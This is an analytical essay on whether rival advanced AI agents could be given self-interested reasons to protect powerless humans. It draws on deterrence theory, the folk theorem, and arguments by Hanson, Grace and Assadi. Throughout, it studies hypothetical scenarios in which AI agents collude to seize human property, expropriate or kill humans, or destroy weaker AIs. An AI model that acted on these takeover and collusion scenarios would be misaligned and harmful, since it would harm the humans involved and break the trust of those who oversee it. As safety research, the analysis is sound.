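# Tying human safety to rival AI agents' own security interests

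## Why a rival would care what happens to humans

Some ideas for keeping humans safe from advanced AI do not require any AI system to value human life. They assume a world with several powerful systems, each wary of the others, and aim to give every system a selfish reason to respond when another harms people. An agent here is a powerful AI system that pursues its own goals and can bargain with other agents or fight them. A pact is an explicit or tacit agreement among agents not to attack one another. A link is any arrangement that gives an agent's rivals a selfish reason to care how it treats humans.

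Suppose two agents, A and B, are at peace. Humans hold land and energy that A could use, and they cannot stop A from taking both. A does not mind killing the people who live on the land. What would make B object?

B might object to A harming humans for any of three reasons. B might care about humans, but then somebody has already given B the values that A lacks, and a scheme that relies on this assumes most of what it was meant to provide. B might instead use what humans supply, such as labour or spare parts, and would then object only while the supply was worth having. Or B might treat A's behaviour towards humans as evidence about its own safety. If A destroys whoever cannot resist, it might destroy B too if B ever became unable to resist. The third reason, which requires neither affection nor trade, is the subject here.

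States have reasoned about one another in this way. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) recounts that Britain was unsure of the extent of Hitler's ambitions for much of the 1930s. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy. Germany had not attacked Britain, but the British revised their estimate of what it would do next. The example is imperfect because Powell also counts Czechoslovakia among the territories that bring military power to whoever holds them, so Britain had reason to care about the territory itself as well as what its seizure revealed about Germany. Czechoslovakia was also a state, like Britain, whereas humans in the A-and-B case are nothing like B.

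An onlooker may also worry about what others will infer if it does nothing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes leaders who choose a damaging war over a concession because other states would take the concession as a sign that they think they would lose too much by using force. He notes that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. On this account, the United States fought over a third party's territory at least partly to influence what others would conclude about it.

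The case assumes, by design, that humans have no leverage of their own. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model of war to examine the situation in which humans have some leverage, but it limits the model to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He thinks such models don't apply between vastly unequal parties, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. A link would have to work when the parties are that unequal, through B's power over A.

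### Commitment problems

In the simplest arrangement, A would promise B to leave humans alone in exchange for some promise from B. This arrangement faces what political scientists call a commitment problem. In Powell's account, the parties to an agreement may have no way to bind themselves to it and may later have reasons to break it. The agreement can then fail even though both parties prefer it to fighting and neither has misunderstood the other.

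The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces an example of the dilemma to David Hume. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would profit if they helped one another. But once the first farmer's corn is harvested, he gains nothing by helping his neighbour in return. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests.

Fearon describes a deadlier version with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. They could settle on peace if there were a sheriff, but without one, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. A and B likewise have no one to enforce an agreement between them.

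Changes in relative strength make promises even harder, because an agent that expects to grow stronger cannot easily commit now to not using that strength later. Powell gives a condition for when this leads to war. Let *d* be the fraction of the disputed goods that fighting destroys, and Δ the amount by which the rising side's chance of victory is about to grow. If the parties are patient enough, the declining side prefers to attack at once when Δ × (1 − *d*) exceeds *d*. If fighting destroys a fifth of the disputed goods, the threshold for Δ is 0.25. B then does better to strike first if A's chance of beating B is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but to wait if it is about to rise only to 0.7.

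Human land and energy could produce such a rise, so one can infer from Powell's model that B may well object when A seizes them. But this objection gives humans very little protection, because it concerns only A's growth. B would object just as much if A had bought the land at a fair price, and would not object to a massacre that left A no stronger. A link between human safety and B's security therefore has to give B a reason to care about the harm itself.

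AI agents might keep promises better than states do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through, and agents that could read each other's code might be able to establish that belief by inspection. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, doubts this for systems built by current methods, which may remain as opaque to one another as human brains are. A reader commented that an advanced system might find it easier to scrutinise another neural network than the other would find it to hide its intentions. If B can read A's plans directly, it has less to learn from watching how A treats people, which would weaken the motive that a link depends on. This, too, is an inference; the post concerns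 commitments between AI systems and says little about commitments to humans.

### Repeated games and punishment

In game theory, a standard substitute for law enforcement is the fear of retaliation. If the parties will meet repeatedly, each can make its future conduct depend on what the other does now. The best-known result of this kind is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who value the future a little less than the present.

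In the strategies behind such results, everyone plays their part in the agreed outcome as long as everyone else does. If one player deviates, the others hold that player's payoff as low as they can for long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating. Then they all return to the agreed outcome. Punishing is often unpleasant for the punishers too, so the strategies must give them a reason to do it. A player who fails to punish becomes the next target, and so does anyone who fails to punish that player. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies also reward those who have carried out a punishment.

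All of this works only if the agents are patient. Patience is usually measured by the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, the players defect in every round if δ is below one half, and lasting cooperation becomes possible once δ reaches one half. A one-off gain of 1 followed by a loss of 1 in every later round gives the same threshold, because the losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, which equals 1 when δ is one half.

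According to the theorem, players who are patient enough can use repeated play to sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose on it. Repetition therefore makes it possible for A and B to settle into a lasting peace in which both spare humans, but it doesn't make this likely, because they could settle just as firmly into a peace in which they divide the planet between them.

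The other concerns games with a known last round. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of this kind, rational players defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small probability that a player is "irrational" in a suitable way can restore cooperation, because a rational player then has a reason to maintain a reputation for irrationality. If this result applies to A and B, which is an inference, B's threats on humans' behalf can be credible even if B does not care about humans. A slight chance that B cares might be enough, if B benefits from leaving A unsure. But the outcome depends on which irrationality the players suspect, and a different suspicion would support a different peace between A and B, which might not protect humans.

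Repetition does not always help. Fearon's gunslingers gain nothing from the prospect of meeting again, since whoever is shot in the back cannot retaliate. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the same worry about AI agents, which expect fewer future dealings as the stakes of a competition for expansion rise, because wiping out a rival becomes possible. One comment on the post suggests that agents could avoid this by using their early dealings to break large decisions into many small ones. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out peace by itself, and observes that the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same military technology before the crisis. For a link to work, A must at least expect B to survive long enough to respond.

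### Why a pact between two does not protect a third

Even if A and B overcome all of this and keep the peace, humans are no safer. They may be worse off, since B is now on good terms with the agent that wants their land.

Economists call this pattern collusion, which Hammond and colleagues describe as generally secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Their example is the German petrol market, where filling stations began in 2017 to adopt software that adjusts prices based on past prices, competitors' behaviour and even the weather. Researchers found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. They infer this from margins, and pricing software is far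 simpler than an agent that could seize a country. But the structure carries over, because the sellers stopped competing with each other at motorists' expense.

Under the theory of punishment, rival AI agents A and B spare each other because each can hurt the other. The folk theorem assures each player only of what it could secure for itself against the others' worst efforts. Humans who can neither resist nor retaliate could secure almost nothing, and if A and B treat them as part of the environment, they are not players at all.

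A pact between A and B can still cover humans. The mathematics does not limit punishment to injuries the punishers themselves have suffered, so A and B could agree to treat any observable event as a breach, whether the death of a human or the felling of a particular tree. The open question is why B would keep its agreement to punish A for a breach that did not harm B.

### Two conditions

That question has two parts, one about A and one about B, and a short formula is useful for each. The formulas express ordinary deterrence reasoning in this report's own notation.

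A will leave humans alone if the punishment it expects is greater than what it gains from harming them. Let *q* be the chance that rivals detect the harm, *r* the chance that a rival responds once it has been detected, *L* the loss that the response imposes on A, and *g* A's gain. The deterrence condition is

*q* × *r* × *L* > *g*.

B will punish if letting the harm pass would cost it more than acting would. Let *D* be what B loses by letting it pass, *c* the cost of punishing, and *b* whatever share of the gains A offers B to look away. The enforcement condition is

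*D* > *c* + *b*.

Both have a counterpart in Fudenberg and Maskin, where punishments must last long enough to cancel the deviator's gain and also be in the punishers' own interest. The formulas are cruder than the theory because they treat the agents as indifferent to risk and reduce a long relationship to a single decision.

As an example of the deterrence condition, let the gain *g* be 2 and the loss *L* be 50, in the same units, and let the chance of detection *q* be 0.8. If A puts the chance that B will respond at 0.1, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is twice the gain, so A holds back. If A puts the chance at 0.04, the expected loss is 1.6 and A goes ahead. The dividing line is 0.05. A fairly small chance of a response can therefore protect people if the response would be severe. But the protection depends on A's estimate of that chance, whatever B would actually do, so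 a modest error can remove it entirely.

Four kinds of link are possible, and each acts mainly on a different term.

| Link | Term it raises | How it would work between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | *D* | If harm to humans passes unanswered, B must expect worse treatment from other agents later |
| Tripwire | *r* | B commits beforehand to respond when a defined event occurs |
| Hostage or pledge | *L* | A forfeits something it values if it breaks its word |
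| Evidence | *q* | B watches how humans fare in order to judge whether A is keeping the whole pact, and so notices harm to them |

Only precedent appears to have been argued at length in writing about AI. The case for the other three has to come from older work on deterrence, commitment and monitoring, by extending its conclusions about states and firms to AI agents.

The terms are not interchangeable. In the example where A puts *r* at 0.04, perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 2, which equals the gain, so better evidence alone could not deter A. A pledge that brought *L* above 62.5 could. But because the left side of the condition is a product, if A is certain that B will look away, *r* is zero and neither detection nor forfeitable wealth makes any difference, unless the forfeit takes effect without B.

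The value of *r* in turn depends on the enforcement condition. Unless B has bound itself in advance to respond, A will judge the chance of a response by comparing *D* with *c* + *b* to see whether B would be better off responding. If B loses nothing when humans die, A has no reason to expect a response.

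## Harm to humans as a precedent that endangers the agents themselves

Human deaths do harm B if they set a precedent that makes other agents more likely to attack B. Several writers have argued that robbing or killing humans would set such a precedent. The argument began with the question of why some groups of people are safe among others.

### Short people and tall people

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined a future economy full of "uploads", software models of particular human brains that can do human jobs and copy themselves. To explain what would keep uploads from seizing everything by force, he compared such a takeover to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could win such a fight if their members could coordinate, yet they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they also know that blond people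 might be killed next week and that nobody can tell where the killing would stop.

Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted uploads to live among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. A footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

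In 2009 he applied it to robots in general. He suggested that choosing what robots to live with is like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so whether the locals will respect their savings matters much more than the locals' other values. If robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, humans could live well on their investments in a world they no longer run.

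Some of Hanson's readers kept raising the possibility that robots would exterminate everyone. He replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), that everyone else could agree today to kill retirees or the idle rich. They don't, partly because coordinating is difficult and the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. The first success would also make the next one easier to organise, so everyone would have more reason to fear later rounds. Well-integrated groups are especially hard to attack because they hear of the plan early, can retaliate against whoever proposed it, and can suggest other victims.

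Hanson kept the argument in a later book about a society of brain emulations, or "ems". According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), humans in that society are too slow to do useful work but own assets that grow as fast as the economy. Rich ems hesitate to support confiscating those assets because their own might be confiscated too. Retired ems, who have savings and run slowly, share many of the humans' interests and may have the political power to defend those interests. But the protection would not have to last long, since Hanson expects the whole era to take only a year or two of human time.

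### Law as a promise to help the weaker side

Katja Grace, who studies the prospects of AI, at first doubted that law could protect humans from far more powerful machines, but later changed her mind somewhat. She begins with a calculation for one powerful agent dealing with one human, which seems to doom humans. The agent should take the person's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the person could produce with it. But if there are many agents, and none is stronger than all the others combined, a thief also has to consider what the others will do.

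Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and the continual conflict hurts everyone. Grace thinks of law as a way out of this conflict. The members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller conflict, so a strong agent that attacks a weak one faces an even stronger majority. The weak party is safe even if it contributes nothing, as long as the majority doesn't decide to make an exception of it.

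Grace finds two obstacles to such an exception that do not depend on human feelings. One is that it is hard to organise, because the conspirators must win over a majority before anyone calls for their punishment. Each person they approach risks punishment too, even for keeping quiet, and the plot becomes easier to notice as it grows.

The other obstacle is the precedent that a successful plot would set. Once a majority has plundered a minority, its members belong to a smaller group in which this has worked before. They have more reason to expect others to join the next plot, and so more reason to join it. Many agents invited into the first plot should therefore expect a significant chance of being victims later. Some may be confident that they will always be on the winning side, but the organisers need a majority, and agents without that confidence are harder to recruit.

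How much fear would be enough? Grace gives no numbers, but a simple model can be built on her argument. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and the agents can take it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each agent's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose also that the precedent creates a chance *p* that the agent later loses everything. On average it ends up worse off when

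(1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) < 1,

which is the same as *p* > *h*. If humans own 2% of everything, a 2.5% chance of later ruin is enough to make the seizure a bad bargain. If they own 40%, the chance would have to exceed 40%. Precedent thus protects modest human holdings much better than large ones, which fits Hanson's remark that the victims must own enough to make the attack pay. It also means that the protection is weakest early on, while humans still own nearly everything.

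This fear is the source of *D* in the enforcement condition for an agent deciding whether to punish someone else's seizure. *D* is the extra danger the agent faces if it lets the harm pass, multiplied by what it stands to lose. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units at stake, would lose 6 by punishing, and has been offered 4 to look away. It will punish only if doing so lowers its own chance of ruin by more than one percentage point. If the seizure has already destroyed everyone's confidence beyond repair, punishing it can't lower that chance, so the agent has no such reason to act.

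Grace admits that human societies may owe some of their stability to compassion and conformity, which machines might lack. To separate these from the effects of law, she considers people most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she has not looked into it extensively. The case for the two other obstacles therefore rests mostly on theory.

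### Why forty-nine states leave Alaska alone

Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the rest of the United States does not expropriate Alaska. He puts the state's total wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. Expropriation is illegal, but the other forty-nine states could amend the constitution, and Alaska would lose a civil war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but Assadi believes the biggest reason is that total expropriation would undermine trust in property everywhere.

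He argues that if a coalition of AIs seized what humans own, the other AIs would see that an owner can lose everything, and each would think it more likely that it could be next. Each AI's property would be less secure, and there would be less for it to buy, because others would work and invest less if they doubted they could keep the proceeds. The second loss matters most for the strongest agents, which may have little fear of being robbed themselves.

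His main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry, requisition crops and end private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. A world war and a civil war account for some of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, so the episode shows that an economy suffers when its producers lose their property. It provides little evidence about what happens when producers take property from a group that produces nothing.

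Assadi nevertheless claims that the protection would survive even if human labour were completely obsolete and humans lived only on what they own. He describes secure property as a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to. He writes that it does not depend on affection, the balance of force or direct trade with the owner. By his argument, taking property from humans whose labour is useless would still weaken the expectation that secures the AIs' own property.

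This is a stronger claim than the one in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein (2026). They too would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Their models suggest that under present law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They expect the new rights to let both sides escape it through many small, mutually beneficial transactions. Assadi objects that their argument assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. His version needs no trade between humans and AIs, so it is the one that would matter to humans without leverage.

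### The farmer and the hen

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think an AI that stole from humans would most likely keep the trust of other AIs. They compare it to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn, whom nobody would consider a thief. AIs could likewise consistently respect one another's property while ignoring that of humans. Two AIs dividing the world between them would not need to declare that most of it belongs to humans, who could offer little resistance. The supplement also describes other ways for AIs to establish trust, such as inspecting one another's minds.

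How much an onlooker learns from a theft depends on what it expected. Suppose B assigns a probability of 0.1 to A being willing to rob anyone weaker, 0.3 to A robbing only humans, and 0.6 to A robbing nobody. If A robs humans, B can rule out the last possibility, and the probability that A would rob anyone weaker rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. But if B already expected most agents to rob humans, and started with probabilities of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, the same theft raises the probability only to about 0.105. Similarly, everybody expects farmers to take eggs, so watching one do it reveals almost nothing about him. This inference from the hen example suggests that the precedent matters only among agents that already expect one another to respect human property.

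The example is less effective against Hanson and Grace, because a farmer needs no accomplices to collect eggs. They are concerned with what everyone learns about whether a majority can organise a seizure, whatever its individual members are like. If one agent could rob humans alone, its success would show only that the others had allowed it. But if the robbery required a large coalition, its success would show that such coalitions are possible, which should worry even an agent that never mistook its neighbours for thieves.

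In one of his answers to comparisons with animals, Assadi argues that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. He borrows Grace's example of ants that could clean the insides of pipes if people could hire them. AIs can talk to humans, so this barrier would not stop the two from trading.

In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that animals seem to grasp, in some sense, that they do not want to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals do not follow the rule themselves, since hogs and cattle sometimes kill people. Filan responded that the pigs' behavior is irrelevant. If precedent worked as Assadi claims, people would spare pigs for fear that more powerful AIs might one day treat people the same way, but people still kill pigs.

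Assadi conceded this. His explanation was that most people have never considered that AIs might come after them, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming. He wondered whether he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, but that most are not. If he is right, most of the people best placed to understand the argument do not act on it, which is at least mild evidence that agents would not either.

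Assadi's favourite counterexample is a man selling ice cream on the beach. He may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon leaves his property alone. In the interview, Assadi adds the condition that both must have started out in the same system of property rights. This fits the calculation about B's expectations, because agents that had developed in an economy where everyone respected human property would learn more from a violation. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that Amazon operates under a state stronger than itself, which is missing from the case of A and B.

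He also looks at historical cases in which a much stronger society met a weaker one. Conquerors often left their subjects a good deal of property, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule and until 1948. Nineteenth-century Tasmania is the most plausible case he knows of in which total expropriation served the interests of those who carried it out. The Tasmanians had been isolated for roughly 12,000 years, had very simple technology, and had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. From this he guesses that humans are in most danger if they suddenly encounter a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs.

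### Where agents could draw the line

Grace acknowledges that her argument is weaker if a clear boundary separates humans from machines, because both of the obstacles she describes shrink. Agents can guess which side the others will take, so nobody has to organise a risky conspiracy. And if no other boundary is as clear, robbing humans may look like a special case, after which everyone can stop. Short people who kill the tall have to worry that hair colour will be next, because height is only one of many traits that divide people, but being human might be a unique dividing line.

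In the interview, Filan proposed a different boundary, under which agents could keep property rights for everyone who does something useful and withdraw them from everyone else. Property encourages work and investment, but taking it from humans who can do no useful work would not discourage useful work. Assadi answered by imagining three grades of AI, with the weakest just above humans. Those weakest AIs are useful now, but better ones will eventually make them obsolete, leaving them in the humans' position, with savings and no work. A rule that allows the useless to be liquidated would therefore be bad for them too.

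A seizure threatens each generation of AIs in turn if agents understand it as taking from owners who have stopped contributing, but it ends when humans have nothing left if agents understand it as taking from humans. The seizure is the same either way, so the strength of the precedent depends on which description agents expect one another to use. Upgrades could also affect the precedent's strength. Filan suggested that designers might make AIs easy to improve, so that some would never become obsolete. Assadi asked why humans could not keep improving too, though his argument does not depend on this.

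In his essay, Assadi says that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gain by moving to another focal point. He considers three alternatives.

The first gives rights only to a single superintelligence. If one AI could rapidly surpass everyone else combined, no other agent's reaction would matter to it, and Assadi accepts that it would then have no selfish reason to respect property. He doubts this will happen. A rapid "software intelligence explosion" requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. Assadi thinks the historical data make this about as likely as not, but those data come from a period when computing power and outside data were also growing. Because both would be held back during an explosion, he puts the chance at 5% to 10%. He also expects AI abilities to develop unevenly, so that AIs work alongside humans for a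 long time before surpassing them. His evidence is the uneven skills of models from around the end of 2025, and such evidence goes out of date quickly.

Rights might instead extend only to agents with superhuman powers of coordination. AIs that could cooperate perfectly would not need property to settle their disputes, so they could rob humans without endangering anything they need. Assadi replies that private information and commitment problems hinder cooperation even between fully rational parties, and he doubts that sharing code would remove these obstacles. An enforcer that AIs build together could contain a hidden back door. And if AIs differ widely in their skill at coordination, there is no obvious point at which rights should stop.

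Filan doubted that humans already have every major advance in coordination. He suggested that AIs might run accurate simulations of one another, and Assadi agreed that this would be useful to anyone choosing a business partner. But Assadi said that, whatever the advance, some useful AIs might lack it, and they would then have reason to fear being next. This reply holds only if the gaps in ability are spread out among the AIs. If one large gap separated humans from every agent worth fearing or employing, those agents could safely use it as the boundary for whom to harm.

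The remaining alternative is for AIs to have rights simply because they are AIs. Assadi points out that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and that wars seldom aim at extermination. He attributes those that do to irrational ideology or to forces built as a deterrent and then used to keep the deterrent credible. He also asks why coalitions should divide AIs from humans when they could include both or, once humans are more fully obsolete, set some AIs against others.

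His case is weakest here. He shows that agents might divide in many other ways, but humans would be an unusually tempting target for whichever coalition formed, because they would be rich and, unlike the tall people that Hanson's short people might rob, unable to fight back. Agents that are rivals in everything else could still agree to rob them. In Assadi's account, only the agents' doubt about where the robbery would end protects humans, and a boundary that everyone recognises would remove much of that doubt.

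### Strikes, chain reactions and partial seizures

Some agents may be so advanced that they don't fear being attacked next. Filan asked about a world in which such AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thought an attack on humans might provoke something like a general strike, with the weaker AIs refusing to work for the same wages, and that the strongest could lose more than they gained. Filan replied that the strongest could kill the weaker AIs as well and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers, a temptation human conquerors do not face. Assadi answered that AIs expecting such an attack could destroy their own data centre so that there was nothing to steal. Simple, repetitive jobs might also call for small models, so the strongest would end up having to replace the ones they killed.

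The strike would give agents that feel safe a reason not to attack humans, but it doesn't support the argument independently, because the weaker AIs would strike only if they saw the attack on humans as a threat to themselves. If they believed such attacks would be limited to humans, they would keep working.

Filan also raised the possibility of a chain reaction. Perhaps no AI has a good reason to rob humans, but each has a 0.5% chance of doing so anyway, and after the first robbery the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 such agents acting independently, the chance that at least one robs humans is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once a robbery goes unanswered, agents have little confidence left in human property, so *D* is smaller for the next robbery. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning". He suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed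 the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan observed that the United States would have had a hard time policing its own president, Andrew Jackson.

The Cherokee case supports the idea that robbing one party changes the expectations of others, but the others in this case were tribes that resembled the victims. As Assadi tells it, President Jefferson had encouraged the Cherokees to take up modern farming, which needed far less land, so that the government could take the rest without harming them. Jackson later broke the government's agreements and removed them to Oklahoma. Other tribes then had good reason to distrust any American offer, and Assadi thinks this made the later Indian Wars worse and more expensive. Nothing in his account suggests that white landowners felt less secure, and in the case of A and B, the agents would be in the landowners' position.

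Jefferson's policy creates a further difficulty because, as Filan noticed, it was also an expropriation, though a limited one. Assadi described it as a semi-coerced sale that was economically rational, though he did not call it just. Agents might similarly take most of what humans own and leave them enough to live on. The precedent argument is about total expropriation, and a partial one under agreed rules would cause much less alarm. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the link was supposed to protect people's wealth or only their lives.

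Even if society adopted his proposal, Assadi would put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at around 5% to 10%, and perhaps twice that if it didn't. He thinks most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer depends on it.

### Blurring the boundary

Since the precedent loses its force when the boundary is clear, most proposed remedies are meant to blur it. Hanson recommends the same law for everyone. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he advises people to keep peace with robots through the same institutions that keep peace among robots and among humans, and to minimise formal differences in how those institutions treat the two groups. An agent then could not disable the courts that protect humans without disabling the courts that protect it. Grace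 agrees that separate laws would be a terrible start. Neither of them draws the awkward implication that special legal protections for humans might help create the boundary that endangers them.

Mixed organisations would give humans and AIs shared interests. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future*, AI arrives through thousands of firms that gradually become hybrids of human and AI workers. These firms could in theory build a separate civilisation in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing factories and buying power from humans. An AI that left the human economy would fall behind those that stayed, provided the rules were not too onerous. This advantage depends on humans having something to lease, so it applies only in the early period. Its lasting effect, if any, would be that agents get used to an economy in which human ownership is normal.

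Grace would also like a vast range of robots and human-machine combinations. If some agents are barely more capable than people, some began as people and some are partly human, any rule for excluding humans will threaten agents near its boundary. Assadi expects the same benefit from AIs with many different levels of skill. But variety helps only if those agents near the boundary have enough power to make trouble.

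Assadi's remedy is to give AIs property rights, by which he means the right to refuse work, earn wages, own assets and make contracts. He would grant these rights to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent and persist across situations, though he thought the models of early 2026 lacked such goals. An AI that owned nothing would have no property to fear for and might have a reason to rebel. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. Denying rights to all AIs would thus make the boundary between humans and AIs more prominent, while ownership would give AIs something to lose if the system collapsed.

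Filan doubted that companies would build AIs that could keep their earnings. Assadi suggested that companies would train them to hand over some of their wages willingly, or that the law could give the company a share. Filan replied that a company able to train AIs to share their wages could presumably make them safe in other ways, so property rights would add little. Assadi thinks these rights would still matter because the values of later AIs may drift from those of the first. The proposal is therefore a safeguard for a time when nobody can rely on the AIs' goodwill.

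Patel compares the arrangement to the way working people support the old. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20% of it to support older people. Few would choose to, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. If the tax rate were 99%, they might leave. AIs might tolerate human claims on the economy for the same reason, as long as those claims were moderate.

A reader of Patel's essay objected that AIs could change the law rather than leave or break it. The reader argued that governments depend on humans today partly because humans do most of the work, and that few groups have kept political power after losing their economic power. The European aristocracy, for example, lost both. This objection is especially damaging to the precedent argument because, while a violent seizure might frighten other agents, a series of ordinary tax rises and court rulings that fell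 mainly on idle human wealth would give them much less reason to think they were next.

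## Harm to humans as a tripwire

Precedent protects humans only if B feels threatened by what happens to them, and B may not when the harm is slow, lawful or plainly confined to humans. A tripwire could work even then, because B would commit in advance to respond to a defined event, such as the killing of a certain number of people, and would make that commitment hard to reverse.

### The garrison in Berlin

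The idea comes from the Cold War. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling asked how the United States could convince the Soviet Union that it would fight for other countries. Nobody doubted that it would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would defend France.

West Berlin was an especially hard case because it lay inside East Germany. Its garrison of about 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 with their allies, could not have stopped the Soviet army. But Schelling wrote that the soldiers could die in a way that left the United States no graceful means of staying out. An attack on the city would therefore have meant war with the United States.

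Such a tripwire needs four things. The first is an event that everyone can recognise, which in Berlin was an attack on a small, precisely mapped piece of ground. The second is someone to observe the event, as the soldiers stationed there could. The third is a response. Schelling thought that nobody had really specified the American one, but that the United States seemed committed to some action in keeping with the provocation, after which the fighting might get out of hand. The fourth is a reason for the other side to believe that the response will come.

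The hardest part is making the aggressor believe the threat. It may expect the defender to relent at the last moment and give what Schelling's children called "one more chance". The defender therefore has to put itself in a position where it cannot avoid reacting, or where doing nothing would harm it too much. Schelling compares this to an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the enemy can no longer expect it to retreat. The threatened response can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out.

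The West's commitment to the eastern half of the city was looser. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments could read their obligations as not requiring force, and they did. Schelling suspects the Soviets had predicted this.

### Do tripwires deter states?

Political scientists have since questioned whether such small forces deter anyone. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that a few soldiers' deaths will push a country into a war it would rather avoid. They also argue that an attacker who expects a response may still go ahead if it can achieve a fait accompli, a rapid conquest that makes the response harder because the attacker already holds the ground.

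They give several examples of deaths that did not lead to war. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing men in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993. By late October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15%. In the early 1990s, peacekeepers were killed in Rwanda, and the reinforcements they were waiting for were never sent.

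Korea is their main example of a fait accompli. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined, partly for that reason. By September the North Koreans put the number of American troops at between 500 and 2,400, and American officials privately called the remaining force a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion the following April, after Kim persuaded him that it would succeed within days. The United States did fight, but too late to deter the invasion.

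Reiter and Poast argue that a British force large enough to slow the German advance might have prevented war in 1914, whereas a token force would not have. German generals assumed that Britain would enter the war, but they invaded Belgium anyway because they expected British troops to arrive too late. Nobody can test this argument directly, and three cases are very few. Reiter and Poast also concede that the American withdrawal from Korea may have been neither necessary nor sufficient for the invasion. Their stronger point is that archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had no attack to deter.

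Surveys test more directly whether soldiers' deaths make the public want to fight. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Musgrave and Ward asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on troops overseas. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. Their follow-up, *The tripwire effect* (2023), used written scenarios and a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once to separate their effects. Reiter and Poast describe the effects found in the pair's surveys as small, limited to some contexts, or absent.

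Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) quotes survey results in which respondents were about 3 percentage points more likely to support an intervention if tens of thousands of American troops were in the victim country than if there were none. A few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty added about 5 points, so it seems to have committed the public slightly more than troops did.

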